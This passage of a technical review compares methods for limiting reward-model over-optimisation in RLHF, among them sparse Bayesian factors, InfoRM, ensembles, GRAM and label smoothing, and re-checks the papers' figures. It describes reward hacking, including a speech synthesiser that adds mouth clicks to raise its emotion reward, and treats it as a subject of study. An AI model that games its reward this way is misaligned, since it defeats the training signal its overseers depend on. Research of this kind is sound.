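where θ_k is how strongly a response shows factor k and Φ_k is that factor's weight for all responses. Both are random quantities that cannot be negative. The randomness in θ represents ambiguity in human preferences, and the randomness in Φ represents uncertainty about the model's weights. Training minimises the average Bradley–Terry loss plus a small penalty that favours values near zero, so that only a few factors matter for any response. If an unfamiliar response activates none of the useful factors, its score stays near the minimum.

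Unlike the uncertainty-weighted ensemble, the method as described does not penalise uncertainty when it ranks responses, so its protection has to come from the sparse factors. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for the plain model to 0.123, although the model was not explicitly trained to ignore length.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples, responses selected with the Bayesian model had the highest gold scores in the comparison, and those selected with the plain model had the lowest. However, the Bayesian model was trained at five times the baselines' learning rate, so some of its advantage may reflect better tuning.

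For PPO, Duan and colleagues report benchmark accuracy instead of gold scores, with average gains of 12.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6.6 for a second Llama model. But the eight scores listed for each starting model average 67.5% and 62.1%, not the printed 62.8% and 55.7%, so the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5 comes from a trivia test and a reading test. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers blind, and on average preferred the PPO-trained Llama-3.1 model in 51% of cases and its starting version in 31%. This suggests that training helped, but it doesn't show that a plain reward model would have done worse.

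Miao and colleagues compress the representation instead. Their model, InfoRM, converts each response into a random code and scores that code. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the information the code contains about the response, measured by the KL divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal distribution. A feature that doesn't help to predict preferences increases the penalty without reducing the Bradley–Terry loss, so training tends to discard it. A feature such as length remains if labellers favour it, because it helps to predict the labels.

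They also add a penalty during PPO, which changes the objective to

r − γ·√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here s is the response's code, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes for the starting model's responses. The square root is the distance from s to μ, with more weight on directions in which the starting model's codes vary little. The penalty is therefore largest for responses with unusual codes, and the team had found that most reward-hacked responses have such codes.

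Miao and colleagues had no gold scores for these runs, so they used GPT-4's judgements. With Llama2-7B on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM beat the worst-case ensemble in 49.1% of comparisons and lost in 16.3%. Its performance on such prompts still declined late in training. Against a plain reward model with a KL penalty, InfoRM without the distance penalty lost slightly more often than it won for two of the four language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. With the distance penalty, it won more often than it lost for all four. But replacing the distance penalty with a KL penalty made only a modest difference on these prompts, so much of the gain may come from having a penalty of some kind.

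### Results in competing papers

Each of these papers reports that its own method works best. The results often look less impressive when another team uses the method as a baseline:

| Method | Result in its own paper | Result in a competing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative ensemble | No over-optimisation under best-of-n, or under PPO with β = 0.01 | Yang and colleagues: worse than GRM, and gold scores fall early under PPO |
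| GRM | Gold score rises under both | Zhang and colleagues: levels off under best-of-n with Gemma-2B, rises then falls under PPO |
| InfoRM | More wins than ensembles after PPO, judged by GPT-4 | Duan and colleagues: average benchmark accuracy almost unchanged after PPO |

Neither result refutes the other, and part of the difference comes from the settings. Yang and colleagues used three ensemble members and no KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues recommended four or five members and needed a small KL penalty to stop over-optimisation under PPO.

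The gold scores are also not fully independent across papers, because Yang et al., Zhang et al. and Duan et al. all used the same gold model. Any bias in that model could favour the same methods in all three papers. Coste et al. used a different gold model, so their result is a useful independent check on the benefit of penalising disagreement.

Label smoothing was only a baseline in these papers, so its poor results are partly due to a lack of tuning, which the methods it was compared with did receive. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison of mean and uncertainty-weighted scores, because both came from the same reward models.

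### Adding smoothing to these methods

Smoothing might still be useful as an addition, but these papers report no gold scores for that combination. The nearest evidence comes from Duan and colleagues, who combined their factors with GRM. On clean data, adding GRM to the Bayesian model changed average RewardBench accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points, so two methods that each help on their own don't necessarily help more together.

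Label smoothing could plausibly help a mean ensemble. In the invented example, one member's score of 7 put a bad response ahead of a good one, by 2.2 to 2.0. If smoothing with ε = 0.1 compressed every member's scores according to the fitted-gap formula, the means would become 1.06 for the bad response and 1.42 for the good one, and best-of-n would pick the good one. Smoothing can thus stop one extreme score from outweighing four moderate ones, although it changes no individual member's ranking. However, smoothing limits gaps on training pairs, and the extreme score may belong to a response unlike any of them. A developer could instead train the members without smoothing and compress their scores afterwards, which would give the same protection for every response.

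With an uncertainty-weighted ensemble, smoothing could weaken the protection. If smoothing multiplies every score by c, it multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², so the combined score is

c·m − λ·c²·v = c·(m − λ·c·v).

Halving the scores therefore has the same effect on the ranking as halving λ. In the example, compression cuts the penalty on the overrated response from 2.88 points to 0.16. The good response still ranks first, but a test that kept λ fixed could not separate the effect of smoothing from that of a weaker penalty. The distance penalty used with InfoRM becomes relatively stronger instead, because halving the reward is like doubling γ. A fair test would tune λ or γ separately for the plain and smoothed reward models, then compare their gold scores.

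## Results in favour of smoothed and soft labels

The best results for uniform smoothing come from *GRAM*, a 2025 paper on a generative reward model. Wang and colleagues call label smoothing "critical" to training the model, although they note that smoothing had not previously helped language models much. GRAM's performance held up under both best-of-n and PPO, while the baselines over-optimised. But GRAM also had a pretraining stage that the baselines lacked, so the difference can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

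### GRAM's two training stages

In the first stage, a language model learns to write two responses to a prompt, one after the other. The loss is

L = −log π(y_a, y_b | x),

where y_a and y_b are the two responses. This needs no preference labels. Its purpose is to teach the network how responses relate to their prompts and to each other. In the second stage, the model reads a prompt with both responses and learns to answer A or B, with ε = 0.1. The team used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, ignored their labels in the first stage, and trained for one epoch per stage.

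To score a single response, GRAM compares it with a reference response in both orders, because such models often favour one position. The reward is the average of two probabilities:

r = [P(A | response shown first) + P(B | response shown second)] / 2.

It therefore always lies between 0 and 1, unlike the score of an ordinary reward model.

### Accuracy with each kind of smoothing

With the 3-billion-parameter version of GRAM, Wang and colleagues compared their own smoothing with what they call "vanilla" smoothing. Together with the plain model from their main results, this gives every combination of smoothing and pretraining. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

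| Pretraining | Smoothing | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| No | Vanilla | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| No | GRAM's own | 66.7 | 80.2 |
| Yes | None | 68.4 | 82.1 |
| Yes | Vanilla | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Yes | GRAM's own | 70.6 | 83.6 |

GRAM's own smoothing improved its results by 1.4 to 2.2 points on both tests, with and without pretraining. The benefit was more consistent than Yang and colleagues or Duan and colleagues found with scalar reward models. The standard errors are roughly 1.5 points for the 1,000 test pairs from Unified-Feedback and 0.7 points for the about 3,000 from RewardBench, so any one of these gains could be partly chance.

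Smoothing was still the smallest of the three improvements. A scalar reward model trained from the same 3-billion-parameter network scored 72.8% on RewardBench. Changing to a generative model added 6.0 points, pretraining another 3.3 and smoothing the last 1.5.

The paper never defines vanilla smoothing. GRAM's own version moves probability only between the answer tokens A and B, so ε = 0.1 gives targets of 0.9 and 0.1. The usual method for language models spreads ε over the whole vocabulary, which for Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens. If that is what "vanilla" means, the wrong answer gets a target of less than one in a million, and the preferred difference between the logits of A and B is

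log(0.9 × 128,000 / 0.1) ≈ 14,

compared with 2.20 for GRAM's version. Vanilla smoothing would then barely restrain the model's confidence in A over B, which would explain its smaller gains. Alternatively, vanilla smoothing could mean spreading ε evenly over A and B, including the correct one. In that case it would be GRAM's smoothing with ε = 0.05, and the comparison would only show that 0.1 worked better.

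Wang and colleagues also varied ε on the pretrained model. RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1 and was lower at 0.01 and above 0.1. For Unified-Feedback, they first report that accuracy rose until ε reached 0.1, and then that it peaked at 71.9% near 0.01. Their main results give 70.4% at 0.1, so the second statement is probably correct. If so, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced accuracy somewhat on familiar data while improving it on unfamiliar data. That trade-off is desirable before optimisation, although choosing ε with RewardBench scores in view slightly inflates those scores.

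### GRAM under best-of-n and PPO

For best-of-n, the team drew up to 244 responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which corresponds to 4.5 nats. The gold model was a scalar reward model trained on preferences from AlpacaFarm, a dataset closely related to the test prompts. Beyond 3 nats, or about 54 samples, the baselines' gold scores declined. GRAM avoided most of this decline.

The paper also plots a "proxy score", but this comes from a separate scalar model trained on 40,000 pairs, whereas the term has so far meant the score from the reward model that selected the responses. The falling gold scores are still evidence of over-optimisation, since drawing more samples can only raise the highest score that the selecting model assigns.

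Under PPO, the baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. With GRAM, both scores rose. No method in the earlier comparisons had better results, but GRAM combines smoothing with pretraining. The baselines include a generative model with vanilla smoothing and no pretraining, and the paper does not exclude it from the decline. If its gold score also fell, vanilla smoothing alone did not prevent over-optimisation.

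One optimisation result does separate smoothing from pretraining. After PPO, GPT-4 compared each language model's answers with those of a reference system. The second column of win rates corrects for answer length:

| Reward model used for PPO | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.56% | 3.08% |
| Plain generative | 6.75% | 5.80% |
| Generative, embeddings frozen | 8.01% | 7.82% |
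| Generative, vanilla smoothing | 8.82% | 7.94% |
| GRAM | 12.63% | 11.12% |

Smoothing raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.1 points, more than a third of the plain model's figure. The team standardised rewards using the mean and variance of the last 1,000 rewards, which cancels any uniform shrinkage, so the gain can't come simply from smaller scores. This result is the best evidence that uniform smoothing can improve a language model trained with PPO.

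This is only one comparison, though. The standard AlpacaEval test has 805 prompts, so the increase in the raw win rate is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of judgements as independent. Freezing the embedding layer, which doesn't change the labels, worked almost as well. The smoothing was also vanilla. If that means spreading ε over the whole vocabulary, it barely limited the model's confidence in A over B, and some other effect must explain the gain. The most useful comparison would be a PPO run with GRAM's own smoothing but without pretraining, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

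The win rates also don't measure over-optimisation directly. The team evaluated the language model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best reward score on validation data, so the table shows only that version from each run.

The sample answers to two prompts are mixed. When asked whether native Australians were really prisoners of England, the language model trained against the smoothed reward model answered yes, while the one trained against the plain generative model questioned the premise. When asked for a verse of a well-known song, the model trained with smoothing invented one that ended in repetition, and the other gave a single line. The team chose both examples to illustrate GRAM's advantage, so the examples provide little evidence of how often smoothing helped.

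### Saturation of bounded rewards

Smoothing might help a generative reward model like GRAM more than a scalar one, because GRAM's reward is a probability and can't rise above 1. An overconfident model gives nearly the same reward to every response that clearly beats the reference, so PPO learns little about which of those responses is better. Smoothing could keep their rewards distinct. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues credit smoothing with reducing overfitting and don't measure whether rewards saturate near 1.

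Suppose three responses have true leads over the reference of −2, 1 and 2 points. An overconfident model makes every lead five times too large. A smoothed model has learned the smoothed preference rates exactly, with ε = 0.1:

| True lead | True preference rate | Overconfident reward | Smoothed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.00005 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.99331 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.99995 | 0.80 |

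The two good responses differ by 0.007 under the overconfident model and by 0.12 under the smoothed one. Standardising the rewards doesn't remove this advantage, because the bad response accounts for most of the spread. If a batch contains the three responses in equal numbers, the good ones are 0.01 standard deviations apart under the overconfident model and 0.45 under the smoothed one.

Saturation matters less for best-of-n, which needs only the order of the rewards, but it can still cause ties through rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so all leads above 6.2 become equal. NiuTrans' *A Generative Foundation Reward Model (GRAM)* (2025), the guide to the released code, describes another way to run best-of-n that avoids these ties by comparing two responses at a time and keeping the one with the higher probability.

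The argument depends on the plain model being overconfident. If its probabilities are already calibrated, smoothing with ε = 0.1 only multiplies every difference between rewards by 0.8, and standardisation cancels the change.

A developer could also reduce saturation without smoothing, by dividing the logit difference by a constant after training or by using the unbounded logit difference itself as the reward. But removing saturation may give PPO more incentive to exploit a response's flaws, because further exploitation gains little once the reward has levelled off near 1.

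To test the saturation explanation, researchers could run PPO with three different rewards: the plain model's probabilities, the same probabilities after rescaling the logits, and the smoothed model's probabilities. If rescaling gave the same gold scores as smoothing, saturation would explain the benefit. Any remaining advantage for the smoothed model would have to come from better judgements.

### Soft labels and hard labels under PPO

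*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026) compares softer and harder targets more directly. Its standard Bradley–Terry model, "BT", trained on each pair's vote shares as soft labels, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. A second version, "BT(Hard)", trained on the majority verdict alone. The soft-label version had smaller score gaps.

For the optimisation tests, the soft-label and hard-label reward models both started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair. A 1-billion-parameter language model wrote the responses, and a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The two models performed similarly under best-of-n sampling with up to 64 samples, or 3.2 nats of KL divergence. Under PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.02, the gold score fell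 quickly with the hard-label model, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. The soft-label model did not show the same rapid decline.

Going by accuracy on RewardBench, one would have expected the opposite, since the hard-label model scored 75.9% and the soft-label model 71.7%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the soft-label model scored 59.3% to the hard-label model's 57.1% and was much better calibrated. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.236, compared with 0.295 for the hard-label model.

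One would expect this pattern if the soft labels mainly shrank the gaps between reward scores. Smaller gaps matter little for best-of-n, but in PPO they act like a larger KL coefficient. The hard-label run may have failed sooner because it optimised harder. The paper plots gold scores over training, but a plot against KL would be needed to tell whether the soft labels also improved the reward model's judgements.

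A third model in the study, which predicts a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response, adds some support for this reading. It also did as well as the others under best-of-n but quickly degraded under PPO. Multiplying all its means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so preference data don't determine how large its rewards are. The rewards could easily have been too large for the KL penalty.

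The paper's own method fixes that scale with two "anchors", labels that record whether a response passes a low quality threshold and whether it passes a high one. This method had the best gold scores under best-of-n and stayed stable under PPO. The anchors come from a strong reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they add information that the soft-label model lacks. Under best-of-n, subtracting a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from the mean improved the gold scores further, so keeping the disagreement as a separate quantity helped with selection, whereas shrinking the gaps had made no clear difference.

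The study gives encouraging but indirect evidence for uniform smoothing. Vote shares soften only the labels of pairs on which people disagreed, whereas uniform smoothing softens all labels equally. The study lacks a control model trained on majority labels with ε equal to the average share of dissenting votes. If that share were 15%, for example, ε = 0.15 would give the same average target with no information about which pairs were disputed. If PPO did not over-optimise against this model either, softening alone would be enough.

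*Secrets of RLHF Part II* used preference strength to decide which labels to soften. Wang and colleagues report that flipping and smoothing labels improve performance "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data". They also recommend smoothing for one group of correctly labelled pairs, those with very strong preferences, because the reward model otherwise overfits them.

### Smoothing in emotional speech synthesis

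Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a favourable result outside text in *RRPO*, where they trained a speech synthesiser to express emotions. Their reward model classifies the emotion in a recording. Instead of PPO, they used DiffRO, which passes the reward model's gradient straight into the synthesiser. With an ordinary reward model, the synthesiser learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward but made the speech worse.

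The team retrained the classifier on 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one speaker, using three regularisers. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 softened the emotion labels, a form of mixup blended pairs of recordings and their labels, and adversarial training exposed the classifier to small changes chosen to mislead it. Twenty listeners then rated the synthesised speech on a five-point scale. With all three regularisers, emotional expression scored 3.78, against 3.65 for DiffRO, and naturalness scored 3.81, against 3.61. The naturalness gain is more relevant because the clicks and harsh consonants had made the speech sound less natural.

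Listeners rated only the full combination, so their scores can't show how much smoothing contributed. The team did add the regularisers one at a time when it measured the classifier's accuracy on three other collections of emotional speech:

| Reward model | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Mandarin) | ESD (Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO's original | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
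| With smoothing and mixup | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| With all three | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

Smoothing came with a gain of 8.4 points on ESD and less than one point on the other two. The paper describes the regularisers as part of an extra round of training on the 10,000 recordings, but it doesn't make clear whether the original model in the first row had that training too. If it didn't, some of the 8.4 points may come from the additional Mandarin data rather than from smoothing.

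The speech experiment also differs from ordinary reward modelling in applying the smoothed targets to the synthesiser's own output, because Wang and colleagues define the reward as the negative of the regularised training loss. With five emotions and ε = 0.1, the intended emotion has a target of 0.92. The smoothed part of the reward is therefore highest when the classifier is 92% confident, and falls if the synthesiser pushes the confidence higher. Under the plain loss, more confidence always increases the reward, even when the synthesiser gains it by adding clicks.

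A text reward model could use the same device. If Δ is a response's lead over a reference response, the negative of the smoothed loss is

log σ(Δ) − εΔ,

which for ε = 0.1 peaks at a lead of 2.20 and then declines. This would discourage extreme scores even on responses unlike the training data, where smoothing the training labels sets no limit. It would also penalise a response that deserved a larger lead, and it would still reward exploiting the model's errors up to the peak.
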